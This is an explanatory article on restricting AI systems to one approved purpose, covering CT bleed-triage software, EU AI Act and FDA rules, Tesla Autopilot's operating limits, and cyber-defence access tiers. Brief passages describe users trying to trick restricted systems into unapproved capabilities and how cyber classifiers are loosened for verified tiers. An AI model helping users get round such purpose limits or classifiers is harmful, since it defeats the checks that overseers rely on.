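# Limiting AI systems to a primary safety-critical purpose

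## What it means to limit an AI system to one purpose

Limiting an AI system to one purpose means deploying it for a single safety-critical function and restricting its other uses. The restriction may be an instruction in a manual or a program that blocks requests on other subjects. People impose such limits because tests cover only the work the testers had in mind, and the results may not hold when the system does other work.

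A hospital might install software whose only job is to check CT scans for bleeding inside the skull and move any scan with a suspected bleed to the front of the radiologist's queue. The radiologist still reads every scan. If the vendor built the software on a broad enough model, though, it could also draft the radiologist's reports, schedule staff or answer patients' questions about their results.

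Products of this kind are on sale. In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared one called Scaida BrainCT-ICH (FDA, 2025). It is cleared to flag suspected bleeds in patients aged 22 and over. It does not remove scans from the queue, and it is not a diagnostic device. In March 2026, the FDA cleared a similar tool, Annalise Enterprise, which looks for brain tissue damaged by a loss of blood supply and never lowers a scan's place in the queue (FDA, 2026).

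The hospital software's *primary purpose* is to move urgent scans forward, the one function for which its maker tested it, the regulator approved it and the hospital deployed it. Anything else the system did, such as drafting reports, would be an *auxiliary function*, whether it supported the primary purpose or was merely convenient. *Scope creep* occurs when a system's uses grow beyond the approved purpose without a new review, whereas in *planned expansion* someone announces and reviews the growth before it happens.

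*Scope Creep & Deployment Beyond Intended Use*, a practitioners' guide to AI governance, describes scope creep as a series of small steps, each reasonable on its face. It gives the made-up example of a chatbot for common questions that staff gradually set up to handle complaints and then refunds, although the original risk assessment never covered binding financial decisions. In the hospital, scope creep might start with a ward doctor who takes the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient can go home, which gives the software a second use even though nobody has changed it.

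One model can take on new work through planned expansion or through creep, and the difference is that planned expansion is reviewed and leaves a record. In January 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared a triage product for CT scans of the body from Aidoc, which also sells bleed detectors. According to Aidoc, the product combines 11 newly cleared conditions with three that already had clearance. In a separate announcement, Aidoc's chief executive described the underlying model as the basis for applications "from triage to report drafting", each of which would go on sale once the FDA had cleared it. In June 2026 Aidoc (2026) announced that a tool that writes preliminary report text on chest X-rays had received a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but is not clearance.

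### Why safety evidence belongs to a use

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes an idea from psychological and educational testing and applies it to machine learning. On one account of validity, validity is a property of a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, not of the test itself. Anyone who relies on the scores has to state the inference first, then the conditions under which it holds. For the bleed detector, the inference might be that patients with bleeds will wait less if radiologists open flagged scans first. Inferring that a patient without a flag has no bleed would require separate evidence.

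*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that traditional safety engineering assesses a self-driving car against the road layouts, speed limits and weather it will meet. It contrasts this with safety work on the most advanced general models, which typically looks at dangers beyond any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that, with few exceptions, nobody can even pose a safety question without first naming a context. One exception they grant is sexual imagery of children, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that their claim is too broad, because some safety measures make sense inside the model while others belong to the system or the deployment. This dispute is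 about where to put the safeguards, and it doesn't undermine the more modest point that a test result holds for the task and conditions of the test.

Human checks on an AI system change with its task. In triage, a radiologist reads every scan, so a scan with a bleed that the software misses is still read in its usual turn. When the software drafts reports, the radiologist checks and edits them instead of dictating, according to a press article in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). A fluent draft that mentions no bleed may well make a tired radiologist look less carefully for one. If the software answers a patient's question at two in the morning, perhaps nobody checks the answer.

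The harm a mistake does also depends on the system's purpose, and developers tune their systems accordingly. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* describes a bleed detector whose developers prioritized catching real bleeds and accepted more false alarms as a result. Of the scans the detector left unflagged, 99.2% had no bleed. This tradeoff is sensible for sorting a queue, but the same settings would be wrong for a doctor who treated each alert as a diagnosis.

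### The same detector in two groups of patients

Error rates take a little arithmetic. Two figures describe a detector: its sensitivity, the share of real bleeds that it flags, and its specificity, the share of bleed-free scans that it correctly leaves alone. Neither gives the figure that a busy radiologist cares about, which is the share of alerts that are correct. That share also depends on how common bleeds are:

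share correct = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

where p is the proportion of scans that show a bleed.

Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The hospital runs it on 10,000 emergency scans, 10% of which show a bleed, and then on 10,000 routine screening scans of people without symptoms, 0.2% of which show one. The numbers in the table are invented.

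| Invented example | Emergency patients | Routine screening |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 1,000 | 20 |
| Bleeds flagged (90%) | 900 | 18 |
| Scans without a bleed | 9,000 | 9,980 |
| False alarms (5%) | 450 | 499 |
| All alerts | 1,350 | 517 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 66.7% | 3.5% |

When a radiologist opens a flagged scan, it shows a bleed two times in three in the emergency group, but only about one time in 29 in the screening group. This is because the screening group has very few true alerts but about the same number of false alarms.

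Most of these inputs are realistic. In *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025) pooled studies of commercial products and found a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 95.1%. For comparison with the 10% figure, *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* reports bleeds in 9.6% of patients with minor trauma and 38.4% of those with major trauma. The screening rate is an illustrative guess.

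The pattern occurs in real hospitals. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage* (Zia, Fletcher and colleagues, 2022) evaluated an Aidoc detector at a trauma centre in Melbourne. Its specificity was about 97% for both emergency patients and inpatients. But bleeds appeared in roughly 6% of the emergency scans, where 65% of alerts (46 of 71) were correct, and in 31% of the inpatient scans, where 93% (127 of 136) were correct.

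The results for outpatients did not fit this pattern. Bleeds were more common among them than among emergency patients, so the formula would predict more reliable alerts, but the software found only 7 of their 13 bleeds and raised 6 false alarms. Zia and colleagues suspect that the scans themselves differed, perhaps because the bleeds were smaller or less bright on the image. Thirteen cases give only a rough estimate, but the result is a reason not to assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one ward to the next.

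*Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026), a Danish study, found the same problem in a larger sample. It tested version 1.0 of a product called RAPID ICH, which the maker has since replaced, on 844 consecutive emergency scans from 2021, 7.5% of which showed a bleed. The product raised 55 correct alerts and 203 false ones, so 21.3% of its alerts were correct. With the accuracy figures from the product's FDA clearance and the same bleed rate, the formula gives about 56%. The gap arose mostly because specificity was 74% on these patients, down from 94.3% in the clearance. A first-year radiology trainee who read the same scans was right in 45.5% of the cases they called positive.

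Alerts can look more reliable in a test set than they will be in a hospital where bleeds are rarer. In the test behind the Scaida clearance, 63.9% of the 294 scans showed a bleed, and the software reached a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 88.7%. About 93% of alerts would be correct with that mix of scans, but only about 38% would be correct at the Danish bleed rate. The maker had a fair reason to include so many bleeds, since sensitivity can't be measured precisely from only a handful, but a hospital has to recalculate the share of correct alerts for its own patients.

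### What general-purpose models changed

A purpose-built bleed detector takes in CT images and outputs a flag. It cannot draft a contract because it can't accept the request or write text. Its design therefore provides much of the limit, and the hospital only has to monitor which scans go in and what people do with the flags. A language model is a general-purpose model, meaning it can do many unrelated tasks, so someone has to add any limit to one purpose after it is built and then test whether the limit works.

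Harrison.ai, the company behind Annalise Enterprise, has both narrow and broad tools. Its stroke tool reports one finding. Its broader model, Harrison.Rad 1.5, interprets a scan using clinical questions and the patient's history, then drafts a report in prose. According to AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai updates radiology foundation model*, the company offers that model for research and has no clearance for clinical use. A tester can list what the stroke tool should do, but a list for the broader model would have no obvious end.

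An *out-of-scope request* falls outside a system's approved purpose, whether or not it is harmful, so a filter against harmful content is not enough to limit a system to that purpose. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a language model in a clinical research platform that is meant only to answer questions about configuration and documentation. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, even a correct answer could breach regulatory boundaries or professional norms.

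There are five ways to limit an AI system to one purpose. A document can state the limit. For example, *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) provides fields for primary intended uses and out-of-scope uses in the model card, a summary sheet for a model. Access rules can restrict who uses the system and for what. Developers can change the model so that it declines other work or lacks the ability to do it. Software around the model can screen requests and answers and withhold any tool that the task does not require. Designers can rank the system's functions so that an auxiliary one gives way whenever it would slow or disturb the primary one.

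### The case for and against a limit

The main argument for a limit is that the hospital knows roughly how often the detector errs on the kinds of patients and the job it was tested on, and each new use makes that estimate less reliable. Limits also reduce misuse. The AI Snake Oil essay gives the example of a phishing email, which is an ordinary email whose malicious part sits behind a link that the model never sees. The only sure way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is therefore to stop it from writing any emails. That restriction would be absurd for a general assistant, but software that sorts brain scans would lose almost nothing, because nobody needs it to write emails.

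But a limit also withholds useful work. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* compares how long scans waited before a radiologist opened them. The median wait for outpatients was 35 minutes for flagged scans and 326 minutes for unflagged ones. For emergency patients, it was 14 and 16 minutes. A hospital that used the software only for emergency patients, where its alerts are more trustworthy than in screening, would lose the much shorter waits for flagged outpatient scans. However, the Melbourne detector missed almost half the bleeds in outpatients.

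Which consideration matters more depends on how much an alert disrupts work. If it only reorders a queue that a radiologist will read to the end anyway, a hospital can tolerate many false alerts. If each alert interrupts someone, radiologists may begin to ignore them, a risk that Zia et al. and Antulov et al. both raise.

Secondary uses are sometimes beneficial. The Melbourne team also ran its detector over 2,916 older scans to look for bleeds that radiologists had overlooked, a use the team called "off-label". It flagged 20 scans whose reports mentioned no bleed. Two of these showed small missed bleeds in patients who had had no follow-up scan, and the emergency department arranged to contact both patients. A strict limit to triage would have ruled out this exercise. But an ethics committee had approved it and a neuroradiologist reviewed the flagged scans, so it supports allowing exceptions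 after review better than it supports having no limits. Report drafting may be another beneficial secondary use. AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* covers a hospital trial of AI drafts for plain X-rays, in which the researchers saw "initial evidence for benefits of draft reporting".

Limits also introduce errors. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes a way to reject off-topic requests, but acknowledges that this kind of filter can let some of them through and can also reject valid requests, perhaps more often for some groups of users than for others.

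Limiting an AI system to one purpose may also lead users to unapproved tools. *Scope Creep & Deployment Beyond Intended Use* claims that users who want a missing capability often try to trick the system into providing it and eventually find a workaround through another channel. The guide offers no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the mechanism is plausible. For example, a radiologist whose approved software will not draft a report can paste the findings into a public chatbot, for which the hospital has no test results and no log.

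## Written limits on purpose and operating conditions

A written limit sets out what a system is for and the conditions in which it should run. The instructions for software that detects bleeding in the head, for example, might limit it to CT head scans of patients aged 22 and over and require a radiologist to read every scan. These instructions can't stop a technician from sending a child's scan to the software. Their force comes from the legal duties attached to them, which vary considerably by field. In Europe, a hospital that changes a system's purpose can take on the manufacturer's duties. In the United States, the stated use of a medical device binds the manufacturer but not the doctor. American carmakers write their own operating conditions for driver assistance, and no regulator has to approve them before the cars go on sale.

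### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility between a *provider*, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and a *deployer*, which uses the system in its work. The vendor of the bleed detector is a provider and the hospital is a deployer.

The *EU AI Act* (2024), archived in AGORA, defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as it appears in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Operating conditions are therefore part of the purpose, so a detector for emergency patients has a different intended purpose from a detector for routine screening, even if the code is identical. Because the definition also covers sales material, a vendor can't write "triage only" in the manual and advertise the product as a second opinion.

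Several other terms are defined in relation to the intended purpose. A system's *performance* is its ability to achieve that purpose. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose which may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. An example is the ward doctor who takes the absence of an alert as an all-clear. The provider of a high-risk system has to consider such misuse when it assesses risks. A *substantial modification* is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Because this definition excludes planned changes, it provides a legal form of planned expansion.

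The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside assessment under EU product law. A bleed detector would normally fall into this group, as medical device software. A system can also be high-risk because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, law enforcement or access to essential services.

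Both routes depend mainly on what the provider says the system is for. In May 2026 the European Commission published non-binding draft guidelines on the classification. As Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises them, the provider has to classify the system before sale, and a system can be high-risk even if nobody has yet used it for the sensitive task. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification, because the system's purpose stays the same.

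This arrangement gives providers a reason to describe their products narrowly. For instance, a company could split a hiring system into a parser, a scorer and a ranking tool, and claim that none of them makes hiring decisions. Under the draft guidelines, authorities would assess such tools as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

### Exemptions for narrow and preparatory tasks

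A narrow purpose can also take a system out of the high-risk category legitimately. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives the conditions. A system on the Annex III list escapes if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision, and if its provider intends it for one of four kinds of work:

- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished;
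- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment or influencing it unless a person properly reviews the result;
- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. According to the explanatory text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the first condition is justified because such limited tasks carry limited risks, and a sensitive setting does not increase those risks.

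That reasoning is sound for some tasks but weak for others. Suppose an employer uses software to copy employment dates from CVs into a table, and recruiters then read every CV. At this stage the software is preparatory. Six months later the recruiters are busy and open only the CVs of applicants whose tables show no gaps. The software hasn't changed and is still documented as preparatory, but its output now determines which applications get read. Under the general condition about material influence, it would seem to lose the exemption, but the four specific conditions refer to what the provider *intended*. A provider that classified the software honestly at the start might never learn that its use had changed.

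A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons before sale, register the system in an EU database and give the documentation to national authorities on request. The exemption does not extend to the product route, so the maker of a bleed detector can't avoid the high-risk rules by calling queue-sorting a preparatory task.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, lists three ways another organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The organisation can put its own name on the system or substantially modify a high-risk system that remains high-risk. It can also change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

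A hospital could do the last of these without writing any code. If it bought an AI assistant to draft letters and then used it to rank patients in the emergency waiting room, it would move the assistant into a use on the Annex III list. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a provider then has to manage the product's risks, write detailed technical documentation, assess the system's conformity or have it assessed, affix the CE mark and register the system. All of this should happen before use, but documentation is harder to assemble after development has ended, and some of it may be nearly impossible for a hospital with no access to the assistant's training data.

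The original vendor stops being the provider of that particular system but must help the hospital that takes over that role. However, if the vendor has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its product into a high-risk system, it owes the hospital no cooperation or documentation. This written limit may deter some hospitals, but it also means that a hospital that ignores it loses the help that would have made the new use safer.

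The rule has a gap in cases like the bleed detector. The detector is already high-risk, so the provision on changing a purpose, which covers only systems that were not high-risk, does not apply to it. A substantial modification requires "a change to an AI system", and a doctor who reads the output differently has arguably not changed the system. Article 26 partly fills the gap by requiring deployers to use high-risk systems according to their instructions. The Commission is preparing further guidelines on Article 25, which may settle how much a deployer has to change before it becomes a provider.

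### What the 2026 amendments changed

None of these high-risk rules binds anyone yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components. The postponement includes Article 6, with its exemptions, and Articles 25 and 26. As of October 2026, the definition of intended purpose is in force, but the duties based on it are not. Medical device law still applies to the bleed detector.

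The delay will have effects beyond 2028 because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the Omnibus, one unit lawfully sold before then exempts later units of the same type and model. Because the test refers only to design changes, an old system could acquire new uses for years without clearly triggering the rules. Systems intended for use by public authorities are the exception and must comply by August 2030.

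Under the Omnibus, a component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software used solely for comfort, efficiency or similar ends is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives an example from the Commission's draft, which predates the final Omnibus. The stated purpose of software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance is efficiency, but the software is a safety component because a fault could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. This should still hold under the final Omnibus, even if the provider labels the function auxiliary.

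The Omnibus specified the help that a system's first provider owes to organisations that change the system's purpose: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A first provider that withholds this help now risks a fine. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report published shortly before the Omnibus became law, warned that such duties could draw companies with no high-risk products of their own into their customers' compliance work, and called for clearer limits. The Omnibus kept the exception for vendors that rule out high-risk use.

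### Intended use and off-label use of medical devices

American device law has a similar concept, *intended use*, but the FDA's regulations define it as the objective intent of the firm responsible for a device's labelling. The agency can infer that intent from the firm's claims, the device's design and how the firm distributes it. Since 2021 the regulations have made clear that a firm is not considered to intend a new use solely because it knows that doctors use its device that way.

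The limits in the clearance for Scaida BrainCT-ICH, the bleed detector, follow from rules for a whole class of products. The FDA created the class in 2018 when it authorised ContaCT, software from Viz.ai that checked CT scans for signs of a blocked large artery and alerted a specialist. Software in this class may analyse images, move urgent ones forward and notify clinicians. It may not mark a location on the original image or remove a case from the reading queue, and the normal reading of scans must continue in parallel.

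The ban on marking a location exists because an arrow pointing at a suspected bleed would guide the radiologist's reading, and the maker would then need evidence about how people read scans with the arrow. The FDA has other classes for software that points out findings or assists with diagnosis, and it asks for different evidence for them. The maker of triage software has to show that it prioritises effectively, for example by shortening the time before someone reviews an urgent scan, while the maker of detection software has to show that readers do better with it than without it.

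A company that wants to sell its triage tool as a diagnostic aid needs a new FDA review. Pre-approved change plans don't remove this requirement, because they generally cover only updates within the existing intended use.

Doctors are in a different position, because the federal statute on medical devices does not limit a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with a patient. Doctors call a use that the label does not cover *off-label*. A radiologist who ran a 16-year-old's scan through software cleared for patients aged 22 and over would not break the FDA's rules, though malpractice law and the hospital's own policies would still apply. If the FDA expects a harmful off-label use, it can require the manufacturer to warn against it on the label.

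There are good reasons for this freedom. Manufacturers rarely test devices on every group that might benefit, especially children, and a doctor may know of evidence that no company has had a commercial reason to submit. But those reasons apply to a doctor making a judgement about one patient. A hospital that routes all its screening scans through an emergency detector makes the judgement once, in a settings menu, and applies it to thousands of people. Nearly all the alerts could then be false, as in the invented example earlier, and individual radiologists might not notice that anyone had made an off-label decision.

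### Operating conditions in driving automation

Engineers who work on driving automation write down a system's operating conditions as its *operational design domain*. J3016, the standard vocabulary published by the engineering association SAE International, defines this domain as the conditions under which a system is designed to function, including road types, geography, weather, time of day and traffic. A domain might be "divided motorways, in daylight, without snow, at up to 130 km/h".

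J3016 also defines levels of automation, and the level determines who has to notice when the car leaves its domain. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its domain and prompts a person to take over when the car is about to leave it. A Level 4 system has to bring the car to a safe state by itself if nobody takes over. Level 5 has no such domain limits.

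To meet the definition of Level 3 or 4, driving software must be able to detect the limits of its operating domain. At Level 2, a carmaker can leave that to the driver and state the domain only in the manual.

### Tesla Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that includes Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla told owners in its manuals that Autosteer was for fully attentive drivers on controlled-access highways, which have ramps instead of junctions so that no traffic crosses them. But the software allowed drivers to switch Autosteer on along many other roads where it could detect the lane.

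In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry turning across a divided highway with junctions near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can only make recommendations, found that the lorry driver had failed to give way and that the car's driver had relied too heavily on the automation. It also blamed a design that let the car's driver use Autopilot in ways that conflicted with Tesla's own guidance. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and find better ways to sense whether the driver is paying attention.

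In March 2019 another driver died when a Model 3 on Autopilot hit a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, also on a highway with junctions. This time the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit where the system could run as a contributing cause. Tesla had told the board that limits based on an operational design domain did not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides whether the surroundings are suitable.

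That reply is consistent with the definition of Level 2, and it has some merit, because a driver can see roadworks or black ice that no map contains. But it assumes that the driver knows the limits, remembers them and will stop using a feature that appears to be working well. A driver who uses the feature on an unsuitable road for a month without incident can come to believe that the road is suitable.

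The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can press for recalls, opened an investigation in August 2021 and closed it in April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot had not been in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the inquiry. It sorted the other 467 as follows:

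| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
| The car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 |

NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It concluded that Tesla had combined permissive rules about where and when Autopilot would operate with a weak system for keeping drivers engaged.

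These figures are better evidence about inattention than about road type, since many of the crashes happened on roads that the manual allowed. In a December 2023 investigation, *The Washington Post* looked for crashes on roads outside the stated limits and found at least eight that were fatal or serious. Neither count includes the number of miles driven on such roads, so neither gives a crash rate.

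In December 2023, while the investigation was still open, Tesla agreed to recall about 2.03 million cars, nearly all the Teslas on American roads. According to the recall filing, Autosteer's controls might not be prominent or broad enough to prevent misuse. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis but sent out a software update. The update made warnings more visible, added checks when drivers used Autosteer outside controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. These changes made the written limit harder to ignore, but drivers could still use Autosteer on roads outside that limit.

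In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry to determine whether the remedy worked. It knew of 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it.

By contrast, General Motors' Super Cruise, also a Level 2 system, engages only on roads that the company has mapped in advance, and a camera checks that the driver is looking ahead. The drawbacks are that drivers get no assistance on many roads where it might have helped them, and the company has to keep its maps up to date.

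Restricting a system to certain roads does not solve the other problems. Ford's BlueCruise also limits hands-free driving to mapped highways, but in early 2024 two Fords using it hit stationary vehicles at night, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, killing three people. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems in 2024. It gave Super Cruise its second-lowest grade, "marginal", and both Tesla systems in the test its lowest, "poor".

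Tesla's broader defence is that Autopilot makes driving safer. For the last quarter of 2022, the company reported one crash for every 4.85 million miles driven with Autopilot and one for every 1.40 million miles driven in Teslas without it. The comparison is weak because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway. Even a fair comparison across all roads would not show that the system was safe on roads outside its stated conditions.

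In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, where a Model S on Autopilot ran through a T-junction and killed a woman standing beside a parked car. The jury awarded about $243 million against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot operate on that road. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator and was reaching for a dropped phone, and said it would appeal.

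In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing. In January 2026, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada. The following month, the department announced that Tesla had complied and would keep its licence to sell cars. Tesla's remaining driver-assistance package, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), has a much wider stated operating domain, including city streets. NHTSA opened an investigation into it in October 2025 after reports of cars running red lights and breaking other traffic laws.

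### Why general-purpose models fit badly into purpose-based law

A carmaker can say which roads its software is for, but a statement of purpose for a general-purpose AI model can exclude little, because the AI Act defines such models partly by their ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act also defines performance as the ability to achieve an intended purpose, so a general-purpose model has no single performance figure until someone decides what to use it for.

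The Act deals with this through two sets of rules, which regulate AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Difficulty arises when both sets apply, as they do to an assistant built on a general-purpose model and sold to anyone who wants it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user defines the intended purpose of such a tool by deciding what to do with it, and may therefore take on the provider's obligations.

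This is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, under which the *provider* specifies the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) focus more on the provider. Under them, if a company presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or advertising promote the excluded use. Any limit has to be clear, concrete and the same in all the company's materials.

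The draft would stop a vendor from advertising an assistant to recruiters while banning recruitment in the small print. It would not help much when a vendor sincerely excludes hiring in all its materials but customers use the assistant for hiring anyway. Article 25 would then pass the provider's duties to the customer. Data Protection Report lists using an off-the-shelf generative tool for a high-risk purpose as one way an organisation can become a provider. It gives sifting CVs as an example of a high-risk purpose for an agent that an organisation builds itself. A personnel manager who pastes 50 CVs into a chatbot might therefore make the company responsible for a conformity assessment. Few companies will realise this, and an authority would have trouble finding out.

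Responsibility gets harder to trace as the supply chain grows. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes the developer of the underlying model from the firm that fine-tunes it, the firm that builds it into a product and the organisation that deploys the product. Any of the last three could narrow or widen the purpose. The deployer knows the final use but may have no way to examine the model, and the developer, who knows the model best, may never learn of that use. AI companies also write purposes into their contracts, such as terms on military use, but these terms bind only the parties to the contract.

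### Binding a trained model to a purpose

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose attaching the limit to the model itself, before anyone deploys it. They start from data protection law, where *purpose limitation* means an organisation may use personal data only for purposes compatible with the reason it collected them. They want a similar rule for trained models, which often contain no personal data in the legal sense and so fall outside the original rule.

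The main example is a university hospital that trains a model to predict psychiatric conditions from recordings of patients' voices. The patients volunteer their data to improve psychiatric care, and the researchers anonymize both the data and the model. The hospital then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on the voices of people who apply for insurance by phone. Data protection law does not prevent the sale of an anonymous model. It does cover the model's use on an applicant, but the applicant may have to consent to get insurance. Alternatively, the hospital could share the anonymous recordings, and the insurer could train its own model.

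Under Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal, developers could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes its training data was collected for. Anyone who trained a model would have to prove what those purposes were. Developers whose models could serve a high-risk secondary use would have to register with a supervisory authority, even if their own purpose was harmless. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier base these rules on the claim that a trained model is dangerous simply by existing, and more dangerous the less control the public has over its reuse.

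The AI Act, finalized after Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier wrote, would cover part of the example. Annex III lists risk assessment for health and life insurance, so the insurer could use the model if it met the duties of a high-risk provider. The proposal would prohibit that use, which seems better for the patients, who gave their recordings for psychiatric care. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also expect the rule to help research, since people may share data more willingly if they know where the resulting model can be used.

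The proposal is less convincing as a way to confine a system to the work it was tested for. Its example of a purpose is "medical care", which covers triage, diagnosis, screening and advice to patients, so a hospital could move its bleed detector between all of these without breaking the rule. A narrower wording, such as "flagging suspected bleeds in adult emergency patients", would prohibit those changes but also useful ones. The Melbourne search for overlooked bleeds would have needed an exception, and so presumably would any study of whether the detector works in children.

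The proposal is harder to apply to general-purpose models, whose developers train them on text, from recipes to court judgments, that millions of people wrote for unrelated reasons. Almost no use of such a model would be lawful if the permitted purposes were those of the original writers, but almost every use would be lawful if it were enough that the developer collected the text "to train a general-purpose model". The proposal works best for a narrow model trained on sensitive data from an identifiable group, where someone can say what the people in the dataset agreed to.

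Enforcement would be difficult even there. Anyone who holds a model file can copy it, and a buyer can build the model into a larger system. In the insurance example, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that the psychiatric prediction might become a hidden step in calculating a broader risk score, and the insurer would never need to display or store the prediction itself. An inspector would have to know that the system contained the voice model before asking where the model came from.

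## Access programmes that reserve models for cyber defence

A company that keeps a model only on its own servers can decide what the model will do for each customer. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google used this control to reserve their most capable hacking models for people who defend software.

It is hard to restrict a model to cyber defence because the capability is *dual-use*, meaning that it can serve both protective and harmful ends. A defender looks for a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an intruder could use, and may also have to write an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, to show that it is serious. An attacker needs both too, and might ask a model for them in the same words. Filtering requests by their wording alone can't distinguish defenders from attackers, so the companies also check who is asking.

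### How a company reserves a model

A hospital group's security team might find a flaw in the server that stores its brain scans and want to know whether an intruder could exploit it. Anthropic's generally available models will review the server's code and help to patch known flaws, but they may block an attempt to confirm the flaw by exploiting it. The team can then apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Since October 2026, the program has had three *access tiers*, which are levels of permitted use that a company grants to verified users or organisations.

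The team first proves its identity. The applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The hospital group supplies its legal name, address and registration number. The team then describes its security work and how it will use the model. Approval covers work on the group's own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic does not yet approve products whose customers can prompt the model themselves.

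The tiers differ in the work they permit and in how many people may do it:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised simulated attacks, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
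| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The hospital's team would probably need only Defense Access. To get it, the group must attest that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its access keys at least every seven days. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, and evidence that the testers are professionals, such as certifications or a redacted report from an earlier test. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access, and applicants must list the work they can't do with Red Team Access.

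Approval changes the filters around the model. Anthropic runs *classifiers*, separate models that label requests or answers so that software can block or flag them. It loosens the cyber classifiers according to the tier, but its filters for other dangers, such as those in biology, stay the same. It prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

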